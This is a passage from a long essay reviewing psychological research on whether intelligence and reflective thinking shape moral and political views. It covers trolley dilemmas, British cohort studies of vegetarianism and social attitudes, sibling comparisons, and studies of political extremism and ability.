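Most dilemma studies ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable. But consequentialism in its standard form holds that bringing about the best outcome is a duty, so someone who lets the five die has done wrong. Suppose a permissive person, who dislikes passing judgment, reads about the trolley. She thinks the choice is terrible either way, and she wouldn't blame a bystander for pushing the man or for refusing to. Asked whether pushing him is acceptable, she says yes, and the researcher records a consequentialist answer. Further questions would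 show the difference:

| | May you kill one to save five? | Must you? | May you kill several to save two? | Is it wrong to buy a house instead of giving the money to charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permissive person | Yes | No | No | No |
| Callous person | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute opponent of killing | No | No | No | Could say either |

The first question can't distinguish between the first three people. Process dissociation adds the third question, which identifies the callous person, but the permissive person still gets a high consequentialist score.

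When researchers have asked the second question, the link with reflection has mostly disappeared. Gouiran and Cova describe two studies from *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015). In these studies, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but they were no more likely to call it required (−0.03 and −0.13) and no more willing to do it themselves.

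Justin Landy and Edward Royzman, two of the researchers behind that finding, think reflective people notice more of the considerations on each side and so hesitate to rule anything out. Gouiran and Cova point out that noticing more considerations should sometimes make people stricter. For example, most people see nothing wrong with buying a house instead of giving the money away, but someone who thought harder about the lives the money could have saved might start to doubt this. Yet reflective people are even less likely than others to condemn the buyer.

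Gouiran and Cova therefore propose that reflective people have more moral leniency, a general tendency to judge wrongdoing less harshly. They measured it with ten minor offences that leave little room for nuance. In one, a woman doesn't clean up after her dog because she can't be bothered to walk back for a bag. Lenient people were less religious and less keen on treating criminals harshly. They were no more likely to be moral relativists, who think that right and wrong depend on the person or the society.

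In a study of 455 Americans, more reflective people were a little more lenient in their moral judgments, with correlations of 0.10 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.15 for the logic test. They were more accepting of harmless taboo violations (0.22 and 0.29) and less inclined to condemn people who kept their money or wouldn't risk their lives for strangers (−0.14 and −0.16). A consequentialist should be more accepting of the taboo violations but more critical of the people who kept their money or avoided the risk, so permissiveness fits the two results better than consequentialism does. Reflection was not linked to judgments about the trolley-style dilemmas, so there was no difference there for permissiveness to explain.

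The study of 428 people was their second attempt, and this time they asked about each sacrifice in several ways. Three supposed measures of reflection gave conflicting results. People who did better on the logic test were slightly less likely to call the sacrifice the best option or a duty, and so were people who were more willing to question their own beliefs. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly more likely to call it the best option.

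Leniency accounted for only about 14% of the association between reflection and consequentialist scores, and about 15% of the associations with harmless taboos and with demanding cases in the earlier study. In the second sample, it had almost no correlation with calling the sacrifice appropriate. Gouiran and Cova have good evidence that many "consequentialist" answers come from people who aren't consequentialists, but their explanation for those answers is still mostly unconfirmed.

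### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

Trolley problems mainly test whether people accept harming one person for the sake of many. They barely test the other half of consequentialism, which requires people to count a stranger's welfare as much as their own or their child's. Someone can accept either half and reject the other. A doctor who gives most of her salary to strangers may think it monstrous to push a man in front of a trolley, while a ruthless officer may approve of the push and care nothing for foreigners.

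If intelligence or reflection led people to consequentialism, they should accept its demands for impartiality and personal sacrifice as well as its permission to harm one person to save several. Gouiran and Cova made the dilemmas a stricter test of impartiality by making the victim the agent's child, partner or friend, and reflective people were no more willing than others to approve. They also cite research showing that people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test tend to be less willing to help others at great personal cost. Their own cases about charity and burning buildings suggest the same, though a person who doesn't condemn others for keeping their money may still give away a lot of her own.

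Bostyn and colleagues tested only the first half. They allow that intelligence might still correlate with the second half, impartial concern for strangers, which is what matters for de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument that reason leads people to care about everyone equally.

### Whether clever people drift to one theory

There is little evidence in ordinary samples that clever people become consequentialists. Intelligence has shown no link with approving the sacrifice in trolley problems, and reflection mostly predicts a reluctance to condemn.

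That reluctance doesn't amount to a moral theory. A liberal who thinks adults may do as they like in private would excuse the siblings and the man in pyjamas, and so would many people who believe firmly in individual rights. Gouiran and Cova also mention research in which people who are readier to question their own beliefs were slightly less attracted to rules that prohibit an act without exception (correlations of −0.16 and −0.08). By that measure, reflective people's views are less absolute, and in that sense less extreme, even when they reach a verdict most of their neighbours reject, such as tolerating incest.

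Reflection may not be the cause either. People who score high on these tests also tend to be less religious and more liberal, and both could make someone less likely to condemn. This would fit the surveys, in which more able and more reflective people cared less about loyalty, authority and purity.

A near-zero correlation between ability alone and moral answers favours the independence claim, though the same result could appear if ability amplified people's leanings in both directions. Bostyn and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether their highest scorers' answers are more spread out than those of the other participants.

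## British children tested at age ten and questioned again as adults

In most of the studies so far, people took an ability test and answered the moral questions within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell whether ability influenced moral views or the reverse. British researchers have avoided this problem by testing thousands of people as children and asking about their views decades later.

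The 1970 British Cohort Study began as a survey of illness in newborn babies, according to CLOSER's *Dietary data in the 1970 British Cohort Study*. It follows up every few years with nearly everyone born in Great Britain in one week of April 1970, about 17,000 people. When the children were ten, their teachers gave them four tests, in which they defined words, added a fourth word to sets such as "orange, banana, strawberry", repeated strings of digits and completed patterns. Researchers later combined the results into an IQ score.

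A ten-year-old hasn't been to university, chosen a career or voted, so none of these can have affected the score. But an early test doesn't rule out a common cause. Parents who keep many books at home may give their children both a large vocabulary and political opinions. The vocabulary would then predict the opinions without causing them.

### Giving up meat

Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007) studied 8,170 members of the cohort who had taken the tests at ten and described their diet at 30 (*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*). Of these, 366 (4.5%) said they were vegetarian, although a third of them also said they ate fish or chicken. Vegetarianism was therefore rare in this generation, and fairly demanding for people who held to it on principle.

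Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) When Gale and colleagues compared people of the same sex, social class and qualifications, the figure fell to 1.20, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 1.36. Combining each ratio with the overall rate of 4.5% gives roughly these percentages:

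| IQ at age ten | Vegetarian at 30 | Vegetarian at 30, after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 115 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 130 | 7.8% | 6.2% |

A child with an IQ of 130 was nearly twice as likely as an average child to become a vegetarian, but about 92% of children with that IQ still ate meat at 30. The 366 vegetarians had scored about five points higher than everyone else on average, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 13 of them were above 130.

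The rise from 4.3% to 7.8% could occur because able people lean slightly toward vegetarianism (a correlation of about 0.15) or because their attitudes have a spread about 21% wider than other people's. A wider spread would also mean that more able people see nothing wrong with any treatment of animals, but nobody counted them.

Gale and colleagues had information from age 16 for almost half of the sample. Only 32% of those who were vegetarian at 30 had been vegetarian at 16, and nearly all of these had given up meat after they turned 11. A meatless diet therefore can't have raised their scores at ten. People who were vegetarian at 16 had also scored about four points higher than the others, so at least part of the link appeared before anyone went to university.

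The nine vegans, who avoid all animal products, are an exception. They averaged 95.1, almost ten points below the other vegetarians. If more able people tended to adopt the most demanding version of the view, vegans should have scored highest. But with so few vegans, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 106.

It is also unclear how many of the vegetarians had moral reasons for their diet. The interviewers asked what people ate, and some may have avoided meat mainly for their health. Gale and colleagues were mainly interested in whether diet helps to explain why brighter children have less heart disease later. But the vegetarians differed from other people in ways that suggest a wider set of values. About 17% of them worked in education, compared with 9% of non-vegetarians, and they earned no more than others despite being better qualified. Half of them wanted the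 government to redistribute income, compared with 41% of non-vegetarians.

### Liberal about race and sex, conservative about money

Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, used data on 7,070 members of the cohort to see whether ability at ten predicted social attitudes at 30. Opposition to racism, support for working women, socially liberal views and trust in the democratic system tended to go together, so the researchers treated all four as signs of one underlying trait. More able children scored considerably higher on this trait as adults. Their qualifications explained part of the link, but the social class of their jobs explained none of it.

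Batty and colleagues (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, found a similar pattern among 8,804 people born in 1958, except that political trust was largely separate from the other attitudes. Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, reported that children of lower ability were more likely to hold racist views as adults, mostly because they were more likely to hold conservative views. Their British sample of 15,874 equals the two earlier samples combined, so they almost certainly analysed the same people. Their result therefore adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

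In *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, Lewis and Bates (2018) studied two British cohorts, each with more than 7,100 people. They found that children who scored higher on intelligence tests at ten or eleven were more economically conservative in their early thirties. The link remained after they controlled for sex, parents' social class and behaviour problems in childhood. Education and later income or class explained at least part of it.

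One possible reason is self-interest, since able people tend to earn more and so have more to lose from redistribution. In a conference abstract, *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?*, Lewis and Bates say the pattern fits this explanation, but that some of the link remains after accounting for education and class. Perhaps abler people also know more economics, or expect to be rich later.

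So ability predicted liberal views about race and women but conservative views about money. The vegetarians were an exception on money, being abler than average but also more in favour of redistribution, so able Britons did not all reach the same set of opinions.

How people vote is a partial test of whether able people favour unusual positions in general. In *Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood* (2008), Deary, Batty and Gale asked 6,352 members of the 1970 cohort how they had voted in 2001. An extra 15 IQ points multiplied the odds of voting Green rather than Labour by 1.49, and of voting Liberal Democrat rather than Labour by 1.47. When they adjusted for the voters' social class, the figure for the Greens fell to 1.27 and was no longer statistically significant.

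Voters for the UK Independence Party, which was also very small in 2001, had the lowest average childhood score of any party's voters, although the difference from Labour's voters wasn't statistically significant. Able people seem to lean in one direction, though few people voted for either small party. If they were drawn to unusual views in general, both parties should have attracted more of them.

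The voting study also found that each extra 15 points was associated with 38% higher odds of voting at all, 33% higher odds of signing a petition and 65% higher odds of joining a demonstration. This pattern has little to do with what people believe, but it is some evidence that ability makes people more likely to act on their views. If two opposing causes have equally many supporters, the one with abler supporters will probably get more signatures and bigger marches.

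### Comparing brothers and sisters

Controlling for parents' social class removes only some of the effects of family background, because families of the same class can differ in religion, politics and what they talk about at dinner. A better test is to compare siblings, who share all of these, and see whether the abler one has different views.

Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, did this with more than 300 families in Minnesota. The children took IQ tests at an average age of about 15 and answered questions about their politics in their early thirties. Some of the siblings were adopted.

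In the sample as a whole, an extra 15 IQ points went with views about 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26. The more able sibling was also less authoritarian, by 0.35 standard deviations, and more socially liberal, by 0.28. These two differences remained after Edwards and colleagues controlled for education and income. They also cite a study of about 700 Swedish siblings, in which the links between ability and political views were about as strong within families as in the whole sample.

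These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more intelligent people are more liberal only because they grew up in more liberal homes. But they don't rule out influences the siblings didn't share, such as a teacher who took a particular interest in the more intelligent one.

To deal with such influences, Edwards and colleagues used DNA. Earlier research had identified many small genetic differences that go with slightly higher test scores, and a person's polygenic score adds them up. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so once researchers have allowed for the parents' polygenic scores, differences in the children's polygenic scores are due to chance, and no teacher or school can have influenced them. If the children who by chance got higher polygenic scores have more liberal views, something about their genes probably led to those views.

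They did have more liberal views. The estimated effect of 15 IQ points on the combined scale was 0.54 standard deviations, suspiciously large because it exceeds the ordinary link of 0.35. Edwards and colleagues calculated that, with their sample size, they had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3. Studies like that tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect. When the researchers also controlled for education and income, none of the genetic results was statistically significant.

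Some of the genetic variants might also affect politics other than through intelligence, for example by making people more open to new experiences. And if clever people often marry liberal ones, their children will tend to inherit genes for both, so a score built to predict intelligence will pick up some genes that influence politics. The sibling comparison avoids this second problem and is the more convincing half of the study. It makes a causal effect of ability on social attitudes likely, but gives little evidence of how that effect works.

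### Better reasoning, or quicker absorption of educated opinion

One explanation is that abler people reason better about social questions. They know more facts, and they may rely less on stereotypes because they find it easier to think about each case separately. Another is that they are quicker to notice and adopt the beliefs of educated people around them. Their views would result partly from thinking about the issue if the first explanation is right, but would depend on the people around them if the second is.

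Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, followed 2,769 young people in Minnesota from age 17 to 29. Their parents had taken part in the survey described earlier, in which more able people tended to reject traditional norms mainly if they had attended college. At 17, the children's intelligence was unrelated to how traditional their views were. According to PsyPost, those who later went to college were slightly more traditional at that age than the rest. In their twenties, the brightest students became much less traditional, but among those who never went to college, intelligence made no difference to how their views changed.

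If better reasoning were enough, bright 17-year-olds should already have been ahead, and bright people who went straight to work should have changed their views too. A defender of the reasoning explanation could answer that people need material to reason about, which many first find at university. Isen and colleagues think that professors and courses probably matter more than fellow students, because peers usually find it harder to persuade abler people. They also consider that bright students may recognise which views carry prestige and adjust their own.

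This need not contradict Edwards and colleagues' finding that education explained little of the difference between siblings. Controlling for years of education assumes that ability has the same effect on everyone, whether or not they go to college. If ability matters only among people who go, its average effect can remain large after that control, even though the effect requires college.

Vegetarianism seems to have developed differently. The British teenagers who had given up meat by 16 were already more able than average, and they gave it up too early for university to have been the cause.

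Economic views offer another way to distinguish between the explanations. Abler Britons in the two cohorts leaned right on economics, but abler Minnesotans, questioned between 2017 and 2023, leaned left. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychology studies, also found a small correlation (0.108) between IQ and progressive economic views. A meta-analysis that Edwards and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.07 in the conservative direction, but results varied widely between studies.

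Edwards and colleagues suggest that political parties may have changed the pattern. In the 2010s, educated Americans moved left on social issues, and some may then have adopted the economic opinions of their new allies. As an example of how readily people do this, the researchers note that 37% of Republican activists supported price controls before President Nixon introduced them, and 82% did afterwards.

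PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology* describes a study in which the Swedish political scientist Rafael Ahlskog compared twins' polygenic scores for ability with their answers to more than thirty questions about policy. He found that the effect of the score on economic views reversed depending on the class the twins grew up in. This would make sense if ability helps people see which policies would benefit families like theirs. Ability would then amplify the differences in economic views between people from different classes.

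None of this shows that able people merely copy their surroundings. The link with social liberalism has appeared in Britain, Sweden and the United States, whose universities have fairly similar values. Edwards and colleagues note that more than 90% of the variation between studies of ability and politics comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. If intelligence changed people's moral tastes in the same way everywhere, the results should be more uniform, though some of the variation must come from different tests and questionnaires.

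### Kanazawa's theory of new values

In *Why Liberals and Atheists Are More Intelligent* (2010), the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argues that general intelligence evolved to deal with problems our ancestors had never met before. They could rely on instinct for most matters, but a flash flood or a sudden drought required thought. If so, he reasons, intelligent people today should be more likely than others to adopt values that would have been new to our ancestors, but no more likely to hold old ones, such as caring about their children.

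Kanazawa defines liberalism as concern for unrelated people and willingness to give up one's own resources for them. He counts it as a new value because, he says, our ancestors mostly helped relatives and allies. He found that young Americans who called themselves liberal, or not religious, had scored higher on a vocabulary test as teenagers. Vegetarianism would fit the theory too, since humans have always eaten meat.

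This is a kind of originality claim, but a more specific one, in which able people will favour whatever is new to the species. In 2006, Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan objected to an earlier version of the theory, pointing out that an adaptation is something the members of a species share, like hands, while general intelligence describes how people differ from one another on tests. In 2011, the anthropologist Kim Hill and his colleagues reported that in 32 societies of hunter-gatherers, most people in a camp were not close relatives. If our ancestors lived in similar groups, cooperating with unrelated people isn't new to the species.

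"New" is also so broad a word that the theory can be made to fit almost any modern opinion that turns out to be popular with able people. Fascism, monotheism, factory farming and the stock exchange would all have been new to someone living 100,000 years ago. Kanazawa's definition does clearly predict that able people will be more willing to give up their money for strangers, but Lewis and Bates found that able people in the British cohorts were more economically conservative.

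### Did rising test scores make people more moral?

If ability makes people more tolerant, a whole society might become more tolerant as its test scores rise. During the twentieth century, average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries, with the largest gains on tests of abstract reasoning. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it.

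Flynn thought this change might have improved people's morals, because moral argument often requires taking a hypothetical seriously. In a 2013 talk, he described asking his father's generation how they would feel if they woke up black. They dismissed the question as stupid, because nobody they knew had ever woken up black. Someone who won't imagine being in another person's place can't use that exercise to test whether they treat that person fairly.

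In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a "moral Flynn effect", in which better abstract reasoning helped to reduce violence and prejudice. He supported the idea with evidence like that from the 1970 cohort. He specified that he meant classical liberalism, with its emphasis on individual freedom, and not the whole programme of the modern left, so the cohort results on economic views don't refute him.

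The rise in test scores seems too small to explain most of the change in attitudes. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 87% did in 2013. Test scores would have risen by about 16 points in that time, or 1.1 standard deviations. If ability correlates with tolerance at 0.3, which is similar to the differences between siblings in Minnesota, the rise in scores should have moved the average attitude by 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33 standard deviations. Approval would then have gone from 4% to about 8%.

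Pinker could answer that the effects add up across a society in a way that comparisons between individuals miss. If more people can follow an argument for equal rights, more politicians will make it, and judges and teachers will act on it. This is possible, but the cohort studies can't support it because they only compare people who lived in the same society at the same time.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that rising test scores made people more tolerant. In Norway, the scores of men called up for military service peaked among those born in the mid-1970s and then fell, but Norwegians continued to become more accepting of gay people, and the country introduced same-sex marriage in 2009. More schooling, greater wealth and contact with different kinds of people could each have raised both test scores and tolerance.

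It is also doubtful that the Flynn effect is a rise in intelligence in the sense used here. Scores rose much more on some tests than on others, and Flynn himself thought our great-grandparents weren't stupid but had less practice with abstract categories and hypothetical questions. If this practice changed people's morals, the change came more from a habit of thought that schools and modern jobs encourage than from general ability.

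### The same children in another period

People born in 1970 grew up when opposition to racism and support for working women were gaining ground, especially among the educated. Vegetarianism was also becoming more respectable. Gale and colleagues recount that in 1930 Robert Hutchison told the British Medical Association that vegetarianism was "apt to fill a man with wind and self-righteousness". Equally bright children born in 1870 might not have been ahead of their time in the same ways.

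If better reasoning explains able people's moral views, they should have been more likely than others to oppose slavery's legacy and support votes for women, and less likely to accept fashionable ideas that later turned out to be badly wrong. If they instead absorbed educated opinion, they would have adopted its bad ideas along with its good ones.

The history of eugenics is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In early twentieth-century Britain, eugenics attracted many progressive intellectuals, including the economist John Maynard Keynes and the social reformers Beatrice and Sidney Webb. They could offer sophisticated arguments for discouraging supposedly inferior people from having children. But plenty of able people opposed eugenics, and these supporters are famous examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary people who did well on ability tests at ten were more likely to support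 eugenics thirty years later.

In an interview republished by Nordot, Edwards points out that both clever and dull people once fought over questions that now seem ludicrous, such as the divine right of kings and how the clergy should dress.

The two British cohorts can't settle the matter because they were born only 12 years apart. The changeable link between intelligence and economic views suggests that many of these children would have held different opinions in another period. Their opposition to racism may have depended less on the times, since the sibling studies found a link between intelligence and social attitudes in two countries. A stronger test would need children who grew up where educated people were more traditional or more prejudiced than others. If the abler children still became more tolerant than their neighbours, they could not have done so by absorbing the opinions of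 educated people.

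## Whether people at the political extremes are more intelligent

The British cohort studies show which side able people tend to take, but leaning left or right is different from holding radical views. Several researchers have compared people at both ends of the political spectrum with people in the middle and reached opposite conclusions about which group is more able.

Political position is only a rough guide to moral stance. In *Exploring exceptional minds* (2026), Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost asked 158 German adults to place themselves on a scale from left to right and answer questions about four political outlooks. People further to the right believed more in free markets (a correlation of 0.63) and in preserving a shared culture (0.41), and less in equality of outcome (−0.45). But position on the scale was almost unrelated (0.03) to the moral belief that people should live as they like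 if they harm nobody else, so knowing that someone is on the far left or far right wouldn't help you guess whether they hold it.

Political views also depend on beliefs about facts, such as whether a minimum wage destroys jobs.

How people describe themselves is another complication. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) compared where Americans placed themselves politically with the policies they agreed with. Each step away from the centre in self-description went with only about half a step in policy. This may be partly because few people are radical about everything, so their views on separate issues average out.

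### Two opposite predictions

The psychologist Kevin Durrheim reviewed the rival theories in *Theoretical conundrum* (1997). Extremism theory holds that both ends of the political spectrum attract rigid thinkers, who like simple answers and dislike doubt. Others have thought rigidity is mainly a problem on the right. Tetlock (1984) cites several studies in which right-wing people seemed more dogmatic and less tolerant of ambiguity than left-wing people or moderates.

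In one of those studies, from 1985, the psychologist Jim Sidanius defended the opposite prediction about extremists. According to his argument, called context theory, someone with an unpopular position has to defend it against most of the people they meet, which takes knowledge, interest in politics and confidence in their own judgment, whereas a moderate can pick up opinions from the neighbours without much thought. The theory implies that the same opinion could require sophistication in a country where it is unpopular and none in a country where it is common.

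Sidanius could be right even if ability doesn't make anyone more likely to try radical views. Perhaps less able people try them just as often but give them up when they can't answer objections.

There are also two reasons to expect able people to be moderate. They may notice complications that a radical programme leaves out, or they may see which opinions would get them into trouble and keep those to themselves. In the second case, a survey would miss many able radicals.

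### How to look for a curve

An ordinary correlation between ability and political position can't test these predictions, because if both ends score high, they cancel out. Researchers therefore add a squared term. With x running from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), they estimate

IQ = a + bx + cx²

The term bx raises one end and lowers the other. Since (−2)² and 2² are both 4, the term cx² moves both ends in the same direction. Here are three invented examples:

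| Position | 99 − x + x² | 101 + x − x² | 99 − 4x + x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (−2) | 105 | 95 | 111 |
| Left (−1) | 101 | 99 | 104 |
| Centre (0) | 99 | 101 | 99 |
| Right (1) | 99 | 101 | 96 |
| Far right (2) | 101 | 99 | 95 |

In the first example, c is positive and both ends score above the centre. In the second, c is negative and both ends score below it. In the third, c is positive, but the far right scores four points below the centre. A positive squared term means only that the average of the two ends is above the centre (103 against 99 in the third example), so each end is worth checking separately.

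### Clever extremists in America, clever moderates in Brazil

Kemmelmeier (2008), in *Is There a Relationship Between Political Orientation and Cognitive Ability?*, studied 7,279 students at a selective American university and found that those at both political extremes had higher verbal ability than those in the centre. He measured ability with the SAT-Verbal and ACT college entrance tests, according to an extract in Dienekes's *Political orientation and IQ* (2008).

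*Political orientations, intelligence and education* (Rindermann, Flores-Mendoza and Woodley, 2012) starts from a theory that ties intelligence to middle-class habits and norms such as diligence, order and liberty. Carl (2014) reports that average IQ in the paper's Brazilian data was highest among people who called themselves centre-right. This pattern is closer to the second curve.

Both results could be correct. Kemmelmeier's sample contained hardly anyone of low ability, because the students had all got into a selective university. If a country's extremists include both bookish radicals and people with little schooling who are angry at the government, a university sample will include plenty of the first group and almost none of the second. Its extremists will then seem more intelligent than the country's extremists as a whole.

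The centre also combines people who choose the midpoint after weighing both sides with people who choose it because they have no opinion. If 40% of centrists have no opinion and an average IQ of 92, while the rest average 102, the centre as a whole averages 98. Extremists with an average of 100 would then score above the centre as a whole but below the centrists who had weighed both sides. The comparison with those centrists matters more for a question about considered views, but a squared term can't separate them from the centrists with no opinion. Researchers could separate the two groups better by asking people how much they know and care about politics.

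What counts as extreme depends on the country and the scale used. Government-backed health care for everyone is a left-wing cause in the United States, but most conservatives in Britain and Germany accept it. Libertarians are hard to place even within one country, since a person who wants to abolish welfare and legalise all drugs is far right on welfare and far left on drugs. Carl cites evidence that libertarians score higher on ability tests than both conservatives and progressives, but they may be counted as moderates on a single left-right scale.

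### Rigid, certain or hard to sway

The best-known evidence that extremists are rigid thinkers comes from tests of mental flexibility, which overlaps with intelligence but isn't the same thing. The psychologist Leor Zmigrod and her Cambridge colleagues Jason Rentfrow and Trevor Robbins tested more than 700 Americans. In one task, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and flexible people adjust sooner. Strong supporters of either main party did worse on such tests than people with weaker attachments. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Zmigrod suggested that inflexible minds may be drawn to the clarity and safety of group loyalty. Zmigrod (2020) found similar links with nationalism and religion.

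But the participants in the American study rated how far their identity merged with the Democratic or Republican Party. A revolutionary who despises both parties would count as a weak partisan, while a loyal Democrat with ordinary opinions could count as an extreme one. Zmigrod warns, in a review reposted on dagblog, that a "strongly liberal" person need not be radical. So the study is better evidence about party loyalty than about unusual views. It also doesn't show whether rigid people become partisans or years of partisanship make people rigid.

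Costello and Bowes (2022), in *Absolute Certainty and Political Ideology*, studied certainty instead. Across six online samples totaling 2,889 people, about one in three extremists said they were 100% certain that their political beliefs were correct, compared with about one in 15 others. Extremists were thus more likely to be extreme in their certainty too, though most admitted at least a little doubt. If a tenth of the population were extremists, 1,000 people would include about 33 extremists and 60 non-extremists who were completely certain, so most people with no political doubts would not be extremists.

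Certainty is not a sign of low ability either. In *Are economists overconfident?*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten analysed the opinions of 51 economists at seven elite American universities. Those whose answers followed an ideological pattern were more certain than their colleagues, but only on questions about free markets and government intervention.

Mark Brandt and two other psychologists tried to distinguish unthinking extremists from confident ones with anchors, which are irrelevant numbers that pull people's estimates toward them. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *At the Ballot Box*, people who hear that Chicago has fewer than 5 million inhabitants usually guess too high. People who don't think things through should be easily swayed by anchors. Extremists were less affected than moderates, which fits Sidanius's view better than the view that extremists are rigid.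 However, stubbornness might protect a person from an anchor as well as careful thought would.

More recent studies count against the idea that people on the right are more rigid. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), researchers who disagreed about the question designed the tests together. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, they measured how far people failed to change their minds when given evidence. The difference between left and right was negligible, at about 0.05 standard deviations.

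Low ability does seem to go with authoritarian views on both the left and the right. *The Relationship Between Cognitive and Emotional Abilities and Ideological Attitudes Among Adolescents* (2024) used a full ability test and measures of both kinds of authoritarianism with 531 young people. The less able were more likely to hold authoritarian attitudes of either kind, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Adolescents with authoritarian leanings exhibit weaker cognitive ability and emotional intelligence*.

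Rasmussen and Ludeke's *Cognitive ability is a powerful predictor of political tolerance* also supports this. In samples of 805 Danes and 1,603 Americans, ability predicted tolerance better than education, ideology or feeling threatened did, most strongly when tolerance was hardest to extend. An able person may want to abolish income tax, a rare view, and still defend the right of socialists to campaign against them. This could explain some of the conflict between studies, since such a person would count as extreme if extremism is defined by unusual policies but not if it is defined by authoritarian attitudes.

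### Whether the very able are more often extreme

Kemmelmeier's finding was that extremists scored higher on average. It is tempting to conclude that very able people are more often extreme, but that doesn't follow. Imagine two countries of 10,000 people each:

| IQ | People | Extremists in country A | Extremists in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85 | 1,600 | 64 (4%) | 320 (20%) |
| 85 to 115 | 6,800 | 680 (10%) | 544 (8%) |
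| 115 to 130 | 1,360 | 204 (15%) | 109 (8%) |
| Above 130 | 240 | 24 (10%) | 38 (16%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 972 (9.7%) | 1,011 (10.1%) |

In country A, extremists have an average IQ of about 104, four points above the average for everyone else, because few people of low ability hold extreme views. Yet people with IQs above 130 are no more likely to hold extreme views than people between 85 and 115. In country B, extremists have an average IQ of only about 96, but people above 130 are twice as likely to hold extreme views as people between 85 and 115.

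Researchers can test whether extremists score higher on average by comparing the ability scores of many extremists and moderates from the whole population. Testing whether very able people are more often extreme requires a large sample of very able people and a count of those with extreme views. If 4.6% of the population is extreme, counting both ends of the political spectrum, a study would need about 200 people with IQs above 130 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that share among them. A general survey would need almost 9,000 participants to include that many.

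Makowsky and Miller (2014), in *Education, Intelligence, and Attitude Extremity*, at least asked the right question, which is how extreme people's views are at different levels of ability. They used about 2,300 Americans' answers to questions on economic, social and environmental policy, along with their scores on a ten-word vocabulary test. To measure extremity, they squared each answer's distance from the midpoint, so on a five-point scale "strongly agree" scores 1 and "agree" only 0.25.

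More able people were less extreme in all three areas. Makowsky and Miller also examined the most and least extreme people separately, and in both groups the more able people held more moderate views. But among people far from the middle, those with postgraduate education held more extreme views.

As in the British survey of moral foundations, answering habits may explain part of why more able people score as more moderate. People with less education choose the ends of scales more often, according to *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008), which used the World Values Survey. Makowsky and Miller's scoring gives such answers a lot of weight.

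Lin and Bates found the reverse for economic views. In two British samples of 700 people and among 11,563 members of the 1970 cohort, more intelligent people held views further from the prevailing centrist position. The standardized effects ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, so people at IQ 130 would be between 0.24 and 0.8 standard deviations further from it than average. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that radical economic ideas are complicated, so smarter people are more likely to pick them up, whether or not the ideas are correct. That would fit another result in Lin (2022), *Economic attitudes and individual difference*, that more intelligent people knew more economics and formal training made little difference.

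The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on distance from different points. If the average answer to a question about redistribution is 4 out of 5, someone who answers 3 is as moderate as possible by Makowsky and Miller's measure but one point away from the prevailing view.

Krolo and colleagues have the most direct evidence on very able people. Their participants came from a group of 7,023 West German schoolchildren tested at about age nine. The researchers retested the highest scorers and a comparison group at 15, then sent both groups a questionnaire about politics when they were in their forties. The 87 gifted adults who replied had an average IQ of 136, and the 71 who replied from the comparison group averaged 104.

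On the ten-point scale from left to right, the gifted group averaged 4.40 and the comparison group 4.84, a difference that chance could explain. The standard deviation was 1.62 for the gifted group, 1.64 for the comparison group and 1.61 in a national survey. On each of the four political outlooks, the gifted group's views were slightly less spread out than the comparison group's. If intelligence amplified people's leanings or scattered their views, the gifted should have disagreed more among themselves, but there is no sign that they did.

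But 87 people is a small sample, so the true spread among gifted Germans could plausibly be anywhere from 14% narrower to 17% wider than in the national survey. If it were 17% wider, the share in each tail would nearly double, from 2.3% to 4.4%. Gifted people were also more likely to return the questionnaire (81% against 66%), and radicals may have been more or less willing than others to return it.

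Extending a trend from people of ordinary ability would be a risky way to fill this gap. Carl (2017), in *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes*, found that abler Americans generally favoured free markets more, but that those in roughly the top 10% favoured welfare and affirmative action more than those just below them. The 11,563 members of the 1970 cohort whom Lin and Bates analysed should include about 260 with IQs above 130, enough to count how many of the very able hold radical economic views, and whether those views are on the left or the right.

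## The gun-control numbers experiment: whether skill in reasoning widens disagreement

The gifted Germans disagreed about politics no more than other people did, but a left-right scale can't measure how people use their intelligence when someone challenges their opinions. They might use it as a lawyer would, to make a better case for the side they are already on. Able people on opposite sides would then move further apart as they thought more. This is the amplification claim applied to belief, rather than to what able people like the Nuremberg defendants can do for a cause. The best-known test of this claim uses a small table of numbers.

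### A table that misleads at first glance

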